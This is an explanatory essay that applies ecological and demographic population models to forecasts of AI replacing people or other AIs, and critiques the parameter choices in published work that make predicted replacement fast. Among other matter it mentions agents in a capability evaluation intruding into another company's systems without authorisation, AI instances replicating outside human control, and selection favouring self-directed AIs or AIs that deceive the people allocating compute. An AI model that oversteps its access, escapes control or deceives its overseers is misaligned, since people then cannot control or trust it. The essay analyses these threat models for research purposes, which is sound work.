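# Parameter choices that make population models predict very fast AI replacement

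## What does a population model need to predict the speed of AI replacement?

Population models are equations for how a group's size changes over time. Ecologists use them to study species that compete for the same food or territory, and population geneticists use closely related equations to follow a gene variant as it spreads. A standard question in both fields is how long an initially rare group takes to displace an established one. Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion and usually credit the principle to the biologist Georgy Gause, who worked on it in the 1930s. *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) gives the principle in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's later wording: when two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, the one with the higher growth rate replaces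 the other.

The same arithmetic can describe AI systems, because people can count and copy them. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and spare hardware can start another running copy, called an instance. The arithmetic can show how long instances would take to grow from a small to a large share of a total that also includes people, or how long one kind of AI would take to displace another. The formula has only three inputs, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding what they mean for software.

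### The replacement rule

If a newcomer population A multiplies by a factor w(A) each generation and an incumbent population B multiplies by w(B), the ratio A/B multiplies by w(A)/w(B), so its logarithm rises by ln w(A) − ln w(B). This difference in log growth per generation is the selection coefficient, s.

The ratio A/B is also the odds of drawing an A in a random pick from the two populations together, so ln(A/B) is the log odds of A's share. Write p for that share, and after n generations

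ln(p/(1 − p)) = starting value + s × n.

Solved for p, this is the logistic curve, an S shape that climbs slowly while A is rare, fastest when the two populations are equal, and slowly again as the last of B disappears. Solved for n, it gives the number of generations between any two shares. Multiplying by the generation time (roughly, the average age at which parents have their offspring) turns the count into calendar time:

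replacement time = generation time × (change in log odds) ÷ s.

As a running example, suppose the newcomer, A, grows from 1% of the total to 99%. Its odds rise from 1:99 to 99:1, and its log odds from −4.595 to +4.595, a change of 2 ln 99, or 9.19. If s is 0.1, so that A outgrows B by about 10.5% each generation, replacement takes 92 generations. If B instead stays constant at 99 while A keeps doubling, A has to grow from 1 to 9,801, which takes 13.3 doublings.

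Many textbooks write the newcomer's relative growth factor as 1 + s, so s = 0.1 means a 10% advantage per generation and the example takes 96 generations. That difference is too small to matter, but it widens for fast growers. If a population doubles every generation while its rival stays constant, s is 1 in the textbook convention and 0.69 in the logarithmic one, but only the logarithmic value works in the formula above.

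Many populations have no tidy generations, and for them the rule has a continuous version. If A and B grow at rates r(A) and r(B) per year, the log odds rise by r(A) − r(B) each year, and

replacement time = (change in log odds) ÷ (r(A) − r(B)).

Generation time no longer appears in the formula because both growth rates are measured per year. It is needed only to convert an advantage per generation into an answer in years. The formula depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so two populations that both triple every year never replace each other.

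Flores's *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* gives Neanderthals and early modern humans the same birth rate, which falls as their combined number rises, and slightly different death rates. Since crowding lowers both birth rates equally, it cancels out of the ratio of the two populations, which changes exponentially at a rate set by the difference in death rates. Replacement therefore proceeds at the same pace whether both populations are growing or both are shrinking.

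### Limits to growth and mutual harm

Crowding does not always fall on both sides equally. The standard way to allow for that is the pair of Lotka–Volterra competition equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed them in the 1920s and 1930s:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − a₂₂N₂ − a₂₁N₁)

Here r₁ is the intrinsic growth rate of population 1, the rate at which it would grow with plenty of resources and no rivals. The coefficient a₁₁ measures how much each member of population 1 slows that population's growth, and 1/a₁₁ is its carrying capacity, the number at which it stops growing when alone. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much each member of population 2 slows the growth of population 1. Population 1 drives out population 2 if population 1 can grow when it is rare and population 2 is established (a₁₂ smaller than a₂₂), but population 2 cannot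 grow when it is rare and population 1 is established (a₂₁ larger than a₁₁). If each can grow when rare, the two coexist. In biological terms, coexistence is possible when competition within each population is stronger than competition between them (Charret, Louzada and Costa, 2018, *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations*).

With these equations, s is no longer a single number. Newcomers that arrive when the incumbents are at their carrying capacity initially grow at a rate of r₁(1 − a₁₂/a₂₂). If each incumbent hinders newcomers half as much as it hinders other incumbents, the newcomers start out growing at half their intrinsic rate, r₁, and the early part of the replacement takes twice as long as it would at r₁.

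In one special case, replacement never happens. *Civil Wars* (Affili, Dipierro and colleagues, 2020) describes two computer companies that share a market of limited size. Each company's growth rate is its intrinsic rate multiplied by the fraction of the market still unfilled. The faster company gains share while there is room, but once the market is full, both growth rates are zero and the shares stop changing. A newcomer that enters a full market at 1% stays at 1%, even if its intrinsic growth rate is a hundred times its rival's. (The paper later adds a computer virus that one company uses to attack the other, which does shift the shares.) Replacement happens in Flores's model because individuals keep dying and leaving places to fill. So an intrinsic growth rate measured in an empty market can badly overstate s in a crowded one, where the speed depends on how fast places open up and who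 gets them.

### Generations and years

These models usually count time in steps, and the modeller has to supply the length of a step. Charret and colleagues note that each parameter in the stepwise version of the Lotka–Volterra equations is the corresponding parameter in the continuous version multiplied by the time between generations. A modeller who takes a per-generation advantage from one source and a generation time from another has to make sure that the advantage applies to a generation of that length.

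Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two species of foraging animals on a grid of 50 by 50 cells in which food regrows at a steady rate. In each cycle, an animal looks for food within six cells, moves, eats, and dies if it cannot meet its needs. Animals never die of any other cause. The species differ only in fertility. When the other conditions for breeding are met, a resident breeds with a chance of 1 in 80 per cycle, and an invader with a chance of 1 in 10 in one set of runs and 1 in 15 in another. Each run started with 10 invaders and 100 residents. The residents died out after a mean of 654 generations against the more fertile invader and 1,223 against the less fertile one, over ten runs each.

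A generation in Stevenson's model is one cycle of the simulation. The animals do not age, and nothing ties a cycle to the age at which parents breed, so 654 cycles cannot be converted into years. The count can still be used to estimate s. The grid supports about 850 animals, so the log odds change by roughly 9 between the start, at 10 against 100, and the point where one resident is left. Spread over 654 cycles, that is an advantage of about 0.014 per cycle, and over 1,223 cycles about 0.007. The corresponding gaps in breeding chance were far larger, at 0.0875 and 0.054, so only about a sixth or a seventh of the fertility advantage turned into faster replacement. This estimate is rough, since luck decides the fate of the last few residents, but it fits the point about crowded markets, because an animal that is ready to breed in a full landscape still has to find food and space.

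Stevenson's simulations with winters suggest that s should not be treated as a constant. Runs with identical set-ups but different random seeds ranged from exclusion within one season to coexistence for more than a million cycles. When 100 fast breeders started out alone, they stripped the landscape of food and all starved by the end of the first winter.

Generations are easier to convert into years for people, and the Neanderthals are the usual test case. The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled their demographic competition with modern humans in 1989. Roberts and Bricher place that work among the explanations based on interaction between the two populations rather than climate. They write that modern humans reached Europe about 44,000 years ago and that the last reliably dated Neanderthal sites are at least 39,000 years old. With a generation time of 25 years, the 5,000 years between those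 dates amount to 200 generations. For modern humans' share of the population to rise from 1% to 99% in that time, s must be 0.046, an advantage of under 5% per generation that would be hard to notice within a lifetime.

Flores arrives at a still smaller figure, a difference in death rates of 0.3% to 0.8%, from extinction times of 5,000 to 10,000 years. The figure is smaller because Flores defines the extinction time as the time in which the ratio of the two populations falls by a factor of about 2.7, which would take the Neanderthals from 99% of the total to 97%. A fall from 99% to 1% takes 9.19 times as long. For that to happen in the same 5,000 to 10,000 years, the death rates would have to differ by roughly 3% to 7%, which is still a modest advantage but nine times the published one.

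A more detailed model separates the size of a difference between populations from its effect on growth. In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthals by age group, with a generation time of 25 years and no competitor. When they lowered the fertility of the youngest mothers by 8%, the population fell below 5,000, their threshold for extinction, after an average of about 4,800 years. From a starting population of 35,000 women, that is a decline of roughly 1% per generation. The effect on growth was much smaller than 8% because the youngest mothers account for only some of the births. Changes in survival had much larger effects. A 0.4% cut in infant survival did about as much damage as a 2.7% cut in young women's fertility, and a 10% cut in adult survival drove the population extinct almost immediately. A percentage difference in a trait is therefore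 a poor guide to s unless we know how that trait affects growth.

One population can replace another even with no advantage. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, simulated bands of hunter-gatherers that die out at random and leave their territory to a copy of another randomly chosen band. Modern humans kept arriving from Africa, and no Neanderthals went the other way. Modern humans always took over in the end, although s was zero. The replacement formula, with zero in the denominator, would have predicted that replacement takes forever. For AI, the nearest equivalent to migration is probably a company that keeps installing new instances regardless of how well the existing ones do. The speed of that kind of replacement depends on the company's decisions, and one cannot infer a growth advantage from it.

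### Rate errors and level errors

Generation time and s are among the inputs that matter most, because they scale the whole predicted replacement time. Every part of the S-curve takes twice as long as predicted if the true s is half the assumed value, or if the true generation time is twice the assumed value. These rate errors multiply, so a generation time three times too short and an s four times too large make the prediction twelve times too fast.

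A mistake about the starting point, called a level error, instead adds a fixed delay. If A begins with half as many members as the modeller believed, its log odds start lower by ln 2, or 0.69. At s = 0.1, making up the difference takes 7 generations, and A then follows the original curve 7 generations late. A wait before growth begins, such as the time needed to build a data centre, has the same effect.

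| Running example, 1% to 99% | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| As assumed, s = 0.1 | 92 |
| A starts with half the assumed numbers | 99 |
| A starts with a tenth of the assumed numbers | 115 |
| True s is half the assumed value | 184 |
| True s is a tenth of the assumed value | 919 |

Replacement takes 23 generations longer if the starting population is a tenth of the assumed value, and 827 generations longer if s is a tenth of its assumed value. The delay from an error in the starting population also stays the same when the threshold for replacement rises, while the delay from an error in s grows. If A has to reach 99.99% instead of 99%, the baseline rises from 92 generations to 138. Halving the starting population still adds 7 generations, but halving s now adds 138.

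Some kinds of overhead can either delay AI replacement or reduce its rate, depending on how they change as the AI population grows. If every instance loses a fixed 30% of its output, the AI population's share of total output is lower at every moment but climbs just as steeply, so replacement is only delayed. If the lost fraction grows with each doubling of the population, the share climbs less steeply, and a model that omits the overhead gets the rate wrong. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the overhead changes with population size as well as how large it is today, because a 5% overhead that keeps growing can matter much more than one that stays at 30%.

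### What counts as replaced

A model needs to define the end of replacement with a unit as well as a percentage. Headcount is the natural unit for animals, but the models above use different endpoints. Stevenson uses the death of the last resident, and Degioanni and colleagues stop at 5,000 individuals. Kolodny and Feldman measure coexistence as the period in which both populations have shares above 10%. Under the logistic rule, going from 10% to 90% takes a little under half as long as going from 1% to 99%.

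Headcount is a poor measure of an AI population. An instance may be a small program that sorts email or a large one that does a day of skilled work, so it makes little sense to count each as one person. AI instances could make up more than 99% of the combined population while people still did most of the work.

Share of work done is closer than share of headcount to what most people mean by replacement. It is harder to measure, but the formula still applies. If an average instance does a tenth as much work as an average person, AI's share of the work is lower than its share of the headcount by ln 10 in log odds, a lag of 23 generations at s = 0.1. This gap stays constant as long as the ratio does. If output per instance rises or falls as the number of instances grows, the two shares change at different speeds.

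AI's share of resources can also differ from its share of the work. In ecology, resources limit growth, so a population that controls the food also controls its own future numbers. An AI instance that a company owns and runs may do a lot of work but hold no resources, because the income goes to the company, which decides whether to pay for another instance. AI could therefore do 99% of the work in an industry while people kept all the money and the power to reverse the change. A prediction of fast replacement means little unless the forecaster specifies which of these shares will reach 99%.

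Four contested choices in applying the formula to AI all make the predicted replacement faster. Modellers can use copying time, the time needed to duplicate a model's weights and start a new instance, as the generation time. They can treat a lead on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, directly as a growth advantage. They can treat compute, the hardware and running time that every instance uses, as free, which removes the main limit on the number of instances. And they can assume that a thousand copies produce a thousand times the output of one, which ignores the overhead of coordinating them.

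## Which published models and forecasts make the contested choices?

None of the works below lists all four choices as assumptions, so readers have to infer them from the passages on generations, fitness, hardware and coordination. The very short generation times appear in verbal arguments, while the formal models use much longer ones or none at all. But the formal models' assumptions about hardware and coordination are hardly stricter than those in the verbal arguments.

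### Arguments in words

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others. The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions can hold at any speed, and the paper's separate figures for speed vary enormously.

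The fastest rates appear in a story that Hendrycks labels hypothetical. In it, AIs run the development of new AIs and edit their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Several generations fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. These numbers roughly agree, since a thousand edits an hour would produce about 700 million generations in 80 years. A later passage has an AI adapting in hours as much as biological evolution does in hundreds of thousands of years. If we read that as 200,000 years in five hours, the speed-up is about 350 million. In a third passage, a change that takes thousands of years in nature takes a year among AIs. If we read that as 5,000 years in one, the speed-up is 5,000. The paper contains no measurement that would help choose between these rates.

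The paper also uses "generation" for both editing and copying. In the story, each edit starts a new generation. Elsewhere, a generation is a round of copying, and an AI can multiply itself "perfectly without limit", while people need nine months and then about 20 years of schooling and parenting to produce an adult. Exact copying increases the number of AIs but creates no variation, so it cannot drive evolution by itself. Editing can drive it, but only if something compares each edited version with its rivals before the next edit. At a thousand edits an hour, that leaves 3.6 seconds per comparison. Generations would have to be much longer if a version's advantage showed up only in sales or over a week-long project.

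One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests slower replacement. In his account, web browsers evolve through weekly patches and larger changes from year to year, and the path from Mosaic and Netscape Navigator to Chrome took a few decades. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer only in 2022. A browser takes minutes to download, so copying time cannot have determined how quickly new browsers replaced old ones. Users had to notice that one browser was better, and websites had to stop depending on the old one.

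Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, which is close to what the replacement formula needs. But he compares people and AIs almost entirely on ability. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might get the equivalent of 11 days of thought for every second that a person gets. AIs could also read everything ever written on a subject. Hendrycks concludes from such advantages that AIs will be vastly more capable and fit than people. Like the arguments that use benchmarks, this one infers growth from performance without estimating how much faster a more able system would spread.

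In the story, hardware limits the speed of editing, but the copies have no stated price. Hendrycks leaves out coordination costs and also suggests that AIs' collective intelligence could multiply the advantage each already has. He writes that people can maintain perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while AIs could maintain thousands or even millions.

*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), an article in *TIME*, notes that biologists have observed meaningful evolutionary change in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations, and suggests that AIs could evolve faster than that. For a variant to go from 1% to 99% of a population in ten generations requires s = 0.92, which means that its ratio to its rival must grow by a factor of 2.5 every generation. The fruit fly observations show that ten generations can be enough when selection is strong, but not that advantages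 of this size are common, because smaller changes also count as meaningful evolution.

The argument's main conclusion does not depend on any of these speeds. If selection favours selfish systems, they will eventually predominate whether a generation lasts a minute or a year. The speeds matter because they affect whether people would have hours or decades to notice and respond.

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who warned of catastrophe from AI to produce a mathematical model. Three models from 2026 partly meet that challenge for the interaction between human and AI populations, although none is meant to forecast a date.

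### A generation as a product cycle

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection would favour AIs that help people. An individual in their population model is the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference AI model. A larger AI model counts as several individuals, so population size measures compute rather than the number of products in use. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. A human generation of 25 to 30 years therefore spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

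If each training cycle counts as one generation, fruit flies evolve faster than AIs. A laboratory fly takes roughly two weeks to go from egg to breeding adult, while a training cycle takes between three months and a year.

Each instance earns resources, such as revenue, that finance instances in the next cycle. A self-directed instance puts everything into replication and leaves m successors. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people and leaves m(1 − c). Now and then a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware or software, hits all instances at once, and their successors then depend on how well they can restore themselves and how much help people give. For self-directed instances without human help, the average growth rate per cycle is

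γ = p ln h + (1 − p) ln m,

where p is the chance of a shock and h is the number of successors that an instance leaves after one.

Lo and Zhao use p = 0.05, h = 0.5 and m = 1.5 as an example, so γ is 0.35. Against a rival that stays constant, a population growing at that rate needs 26 cycles, or between 6.6 and 26 years, to go from 1% to 99%. If the generation time were instead set to a copying time of ten minutes, with the other values unchanged, the replacement would take less than four and a half hours, with no change in the AIs' earnings or failures.

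The model also covers the replacement of one kind of AI by another. If people treat aligned and self-directed instances alike, and shocks are rare, an aligned type that gives up 5% of its resources each cycle steadily shrinks relative to the self-directed type. After 50 cycles, or one human generation in this example, the ratio between them is about 8% of its starting value. Lo and Zhao describe this as rapid erosion, which it is by the standards of biology, but under the replacement rule the self-directed type needs 179 cycles, or roughly 90 to 110 years, to go from 1% to 99%. Some of the model's other shifts between AI types take even longer.

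The model updates the human population even less often, once per human generation. Aligned behaviour helps the population grow and self-directed behaviour makes it shrink, and the effect strengthens as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of 1,000 simulated histories, alignment became common enough to secure human growth within ten human generations (250 to 300 years) in 52% of cases.

So the model avoids the fast clock. It also avoids benchmark scores, since it defines fitness as the number of instances that reach the next cycle. Its assumptions about compute favor growth more. Every new instance needs financing for its hardware, but each instance finances the same number of successors however many already exist. Chips never become scarce, and customers never run out of work for AIs to do. Whenever γ is positive, the population grows without limit. At γ = 0.35, compute in use rises about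 a million-fold in ten years with four cycles a year, and 33-fold with annual cycles.

Human help is the only resource that runs short. In part of the analysis, people have a fixed capacity to restore AIs after a shock, and a larger AI population has to share it. This can stop growth if AIs are bad at restoring themselves. When Lo and Zhao lower h to 0.0003, so that without human help a shock leaves only three of every 10,000 instances, γ falls to −0.02 and the population can no longer grow indefinitely. The limit comes from repeated crashes rather than a shortage of hardware.

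The model also leaves out the time and compute that instances would spend dividing up work and checking one another's results, so output per instance does not fall as the group grows. In the main version, instances of a lineage share a policy but act independently. An appendix covers the opposite extreme, in which "coordinated" instances all take the same action in each cycle. Selection in the model then favours either full alignment or none.

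Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts, and note that many of the parameters are hard to estimate. The replacement times above therefore follow from their illustrative values and are useful mainly for comparing clocks.

### Models without a calendar

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from AIs that design their own successors. This resembles Hendrycks's story, except that people still decide how much compute each program's descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. A generation is one round of design. Harris imagines each round having a fixed time limit but doesn't give its length in hours or months.

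Faster design does not guarantee improvement in this model. If each program designs only one kind of successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent, selection has no alternatives to act on, so fitness declines and can reach zero. Biological populations avoid this partly because most offspring closely resemble their parents, whereas an AI might design a successor very different from itself.

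Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which only ever produces further copies of itself. Exact copying here protects good designs from being lost when later ones turn out worse, which is a different role from the one it has in the verbal argument. The theorem covers only long-run behaviour and doesn't give the number of generations needed to get close to that level, so a modeller could not convert the result into years even with a known design time.

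Compute limits are easier to include in Harris's framework than in Lo and Zhao's. Harris tracks each program's share of the population, and a limit that shrinks all programs in proportion leaves those shares unchanged, just as crowding cancelled out of Flores's Neanderthal model. This is adequate for one AI replacing another under a common limit, but not for AI replacing people, because people do not need the same hardware.

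Benchmark scores could affect growth in the model if people chose to allocate compute by score. When people allocate compute by their own judgement, and a program can get more by deceiving them, selection favours deception as well as capability. Harris suggests that automated tests, such as task benchmarks, might reduce that pressure. Programs with higher scores would then get more compute and grow faster. This is one setting in which it would be defensible to treat a benchmark lead as a growth advantage, but only if the allocators follow the scores closely.

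Harris leaves out communication between AIs and assumes that a group's value to people is the sum of its members' contributions, so a thousand identical programs are worth exactly a thousand times as much as one. Harris acknowledges that real groups may interact in more complicated ways.

Time is even harder to interpret in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026), which borrows from the ecology of mutualism, where two species benefit each other. The simulations follow human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. After a disturbance, the system takes 23.2 "time units" to recover in the baseline case, 41.4 without governance and 67.8 with excessive governance. Chakraborty does not estimate the parameters from data, so a unit could be a day or a year. The baseline recovery would take about three weeks in the first case and 23 years in the second. Doubling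 every rate in the equations would produce the same path in half as many units.

Recovery takes almost three times as long under excessive governance as in the baseline, whatever the time unit represents. But neither recovery time is a replacement time, because the number of AI agents is fixed and their development levels off. In a grid of different starting points, 40.5% end in what Chakraborty calls AI domination, where AI development is high relative to human viability and governance, even though no AI reproduces. The full version of the model lets cooperation between AIs raise their benefits and penalises conflict, but it has no overhead that rises with group size and no price for compute.

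### When people stop choosing

Much of the difference between Hendrycks's generation time and Lo and Zhao's comes from different assumptions about who controls reproduction. A training cycle of several months fits if companies decide what to build and release. Generations lasting minutes require AIs that build, test and launch their successors without waiting for anyone.

In a 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry debated with the philosopher Maarten Boudry how close that second world is. Boudry had earlier argued, with Simon Friederich, that AI development resembles the domestication of animals because people choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. Both accepted that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous.

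The date of a switch to shorter generations could matter more than anything else in the calculation. In the running example, replacement takes 92 generations at s = 0.1, or 46 years if each generation lasts six months. If generations shrink to a week after ten years, the remaining 72 take less than a year and a half, and the total is about 11 years. If they shrink after 20 years, the total is about 21. In both cases, almost all of the replacement time comes before the switch, so it matters little whether later generations last a day or a week. The example assumes that s stays at 0.1 per generation, which is doubtful if shorter generations allow less improvement.

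The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of the AI 2027 scenario, has about 100,000 AI instances replicating outside human control by November 2026. The public cases that Lo and Zhao cite are smaller. In September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but the company had started them and was paying for them. In a capability evaluation at OpenAI the same year, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is not evidence of a population that finds its own hardware and keeps growing. These cases do not support the figure of 100,000, but they cannot disprove it either, because a hidden population might escape notice.

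Even a correct headcount would reveal little about how fast the population is growing. A population that reached 100,000 in six months would have doubled every 18 days if it started at 100, but every 55 days if it started at 10,000. That threefold difference in growth rate would lead to very different predictions for the following year. Early growth might also come from poorly protected machines that are easy to take over, in which case neither rate would reliably predict growth after those machines run out.

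The expected split between verbal and formal work therefore holds for generation time but not for the other choices. No formal model here uses copying time as the generation time, and none assumes that benchmark leads automatically turn into growth. But in Lo and Zhao's model, AIs can expand their hardware forever at a constant yield, and all three models omit the overhead of working together. This shared omission is not evidence that the overhead is small, because none of the papers measures it.

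| Source | Clock | Fitness measure | Cost of compute | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, paper | Edits, up to thousands an hour; elsewhere hours or a year | Rate of spread, inferred largely from ability | No price; hardware limits editing speed | Groups multiply their members' advantages |
| Hendrycks, *TIME* | Possibly faster than fruit flies | Influence and economic value | Not discussed | Not discussed |
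| Lo and Zhao | Training and deployment cycle of 3 to 12 months | Instances that reach the next cycle | Paid from earnings at a constant yield, with no ceiling | No overhead |
| Harris | One round of design, with no calendar length | Compute that people allocate to descendants | A proportional limit leaves shares unchanged | No communication; contributions add up |
| Chakraborty | Unlabelled time units | None; the number of agents is fixed | No price | Cooperation can add benefits; no overhead |

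## Is the time it takes to copy an AI its generation time?

The time it takes to copy an AI is usually not its generation time. Copying a model's weights and starting a new instance can take minutes, but a generation runs from the start of one instance to the start of the instances that descend from it, and copying is only the last step. Similarly, childbirth takes hours, but a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. Copying time is the right measure of generation time when hardware is idle and nothing else delays the next copy. Even then, it describes only how fast instances multiply, not how fast they come to differ from one another.

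### Where copying fits into a generation

Demographers link generation time to growth through the Euler–Lotka equation. Epidemiologists use the same equation, with infections in place of births. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, derive it in two steps for a population that grows at a steady rate r. Let b(t) be the number of births per unit of time at time t. Let n(a) be the rate at which individuals produce offspring at age a, averaged over everyone born a years earlier, including those who have since died. Adding up the births to parents of every age gives all the births at time t:

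b(t) = ∫ b(t − a) n(a) da.

Steady growth also means that b(t − a) = b(t) e^(−ra). Putting this into the first equation and dividing by b(t) gives

1 = ∫ e^(−ra) n(a) da.

The integral of n(a) alone is R, the number of offspring that an average individual leaves over its whole life. Dividing n(a) by R gives the distribution of parents' ages when their offspring arrive, and the mean of that distribution is the generation time, T. If all offspring arrive when their parents are exactly T old, the equation reduces to R = e^(rT), or

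r = ln R ÷ T.

Copying time enters these equations only as part of the parent's age. If an instance has to work for 180 days to earn enough for another one, and copying then takes an hour, the generation time is 180 days and one hour. Faster storage that cut the copying time to a minute would shorten the generation by about 0.02%. Waiting for chips, customers or a manager's approval lengthens a generation just as waiting for money does. In Harris's model, people decide which designs to run, so even a very fast designer may have to wait for a slow decision.

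Parents usually reproduce at varying ages, which makes a population grow faster than the simple formula predicts. Early offspring start reproducing sooner, and this more than offsets the delay from late ones. If an instance leaves 1.5 successors at an average age of six months, the population grows 2.25-fold a year when every successor arrives at exactly six months, and 2.7-fold when the ages follow an exponential distribution, in which many successors arrive early and a few very late.

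With software, it can be hard to say which individual is the parent. When a cloud service starts an instance from a stored file, for example, no running instance produced it. Lo and Zhao count the new instances that an instance's resources finance as its offspring. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) instead traces descent through the weights. It defines a child as a model made by fine-tuning its parent (training it further on new data), so a thousand identical copies add nothing to the family tree. Either definition can give a valid generation time, depending on the question. Financing determines how fast instances multiply, and fine-tuning is one of the processes that determine how fast heritable differences arise.

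### Matching the advantage to the clock

In the running example, A has an advantage of s = 0.1 and needs 92 generations to go from 1% to 99%. At one hour per generation that takes 3.8 days, and at six months per generation it takes 46 years. These times differ by a factor of about 4,400, so they cannot both be right for the same two populations.

Suppose s = 0.1 comes from comparing A and B over a six-month product cycle. A modeller who uses one-hour generations has to spread that advantage over the 4,383 hours in six months, which gives s = 0.000023 per generation. Replacement then takes about 403,000 generations, or 46 years. The model gives 3.8 days only if the modeller switches to one-hour generations but keeps s = 0.1. For that to be right, A would have to outgrow B by 10.5% every hour, or 11-fold every day.

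Verbal arguments can lead to this mistake when they compare generation times but omit the advantage. *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts a human generation of two decades with the days it could take to reproduce a hardware configuration in new parts. Even if that figure is right, it is only one of the two inputs. A population with a generation time of three days could still grow by only 1% a year.

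Modellers can avoid the problem by measuring growth in calendar time. In the running example with six-month cycles, A's growth rate exceeds B's by 0.2 a year, so A takes 9.19 ÷ 0.2, or about 46 years, to replace B, however one divides the time into generations. Epidemiologists can similarly estimate the growth rate at the start of an outbreak directly from case counts, but they need to assume a distribution of generation times to estimate R, as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains.

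Wallinga and Lipsitch show how much that assumption matters. Hepatitis C grew at about 0.096 a year with a mean generation interval of around 20 years. This implies 2.9 new infections per case if the intervals follow an exponential distribution, but 6.8 if they all last exactly 20 years. The choice of distribution matters less for influenza, because it grows less within one generation. In 45 American cities in 1918, the median growth rate was 0.20 a day, and a Japanese household study gives a mean interval of 2.85 days. These figures imply between 1.57 and 1.77 new infections per case, depending on the distribution assumed, and the observed distribution gives 1.73.

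If an epidemiologist misread the influenza interval as 2.85 hours but kept the observed growth rate, the estimate of R would fall to 1.02 and the forecast of cases would stay the same. If the epidemiologist instead kept R at 1.77, the model would predict that cases multiply about 120-fold a day, when they actually grew by 22% a day. Using copying time as the generation time in a model of AI populations, without changing the number of successors per generation, is the same error as keeping R at 1.77.

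Biologists who study bacteria and parasites also have to choose a unit of time. *The Selective Advantage of the lac Operon for Escherichia coli* reports an experiment in which two strains of gut bacteria competed in mice. The researchers measured how fast the log ratio of the strains changed per day. Using a generation time of 80 minutes, or 18 generations per day, they divided by 18 to get the advantage per generation. If the true generation time were 40 minutes, the advantage per generation would be half as large, but one strain would still displace the other in the same number of days.

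Researchers disagree about how many generations malaria goes through in a year. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* cites one study that assumed six and another that assumed two, and recommends reporting advantages per year. With an advantage of 0.1 per generation, a drug-resistant strain would go from 1% to 99% in 15 years at six generations a year, and in 46 years at two. In malaria, too, "generation" can mean either the division of a cell or transmission from one host to the next. For AI, a new copy inside a data centre is closer to a cell division, and adoption by a new customer is closer to a transmission.

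Even with growth rates in calendar time, a modeller can get the speed of replacement wrong by using the ratio of two rates, because the speed depends on their difference. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticises the common practice of dividing a mutant's growth rate by the original type's. If A grows at 2.2 a year and B at 2.0, replacement takes 46 years, and it takes just as long if the rates are 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing the rates gives A an advantage of 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

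Chevin proposes multiplying the difference in growth rates by the generation time, which gives the advantage per generation. For cells that reproduce by splitting in two and rarely die, the relative difference in growth rates overstates this advantage by a factor of 1.44. The same correction applies to an AI population that doubles every six months. If a newcomer's growth rate is 10% higher, a modeller who treats this as s = 0.1 per generation will predict replacement in 46 years instead of the correct 66.

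A shorter generation can be a real advantage when only one population has it. Suppose both populations leave 1.5 successors per cycle, but A's cycle lasts three months and B's lasts six. A then goes from 1% to 99% in about 11 years. This requires A to produce 1.5 successors in half the time B takes. If the shorter cycle leaves A time to produce only 1.22, the two populations grow equally fast and A has no advantage. When generation times differ in this way, Chevin recommends measuring the advantage over the established population's generation time.

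### How long AI behaviour takes to adjust after human control ends

Lo and Zhao published a count of generations that shows how much the assumed generation time can matter. In one set of their simulations, the population starts with equal numbers of 101 types, ranging from instances that never help people to instances that always do. People at first restrict the reproduction of self-directed AIs and reward aligned ones. After 40 training and deployment cycles, the restriction and the reward both end, and selection starts to favour a different mix.

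The change is slow in all three cases that Lo and Zhao ran, which had different shock probabilities, costs of helping and accuracy of human responses. They averaged the results over 500 random sequences of shocks. During the first human generation, which spans 50 AI generations here, the aligned share averaged at least 87% in every case. In the long run, selection favours aligned shares of 48%, 20% and 38%. The median time to get within five percentage points of those shares ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations.

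With 50 AI generations to each human generation of 25 to 30 years, the shift would take roughly 300 to 1,300 years. If each AI generation lasted an hour, it would take 25 to 92 days. Both figures measure how long some types of AI take to displace others, not how long AIs take to replace people. AIs could complete the whole shift whether they made up 1% or 99% of a combined population of AIs and people.

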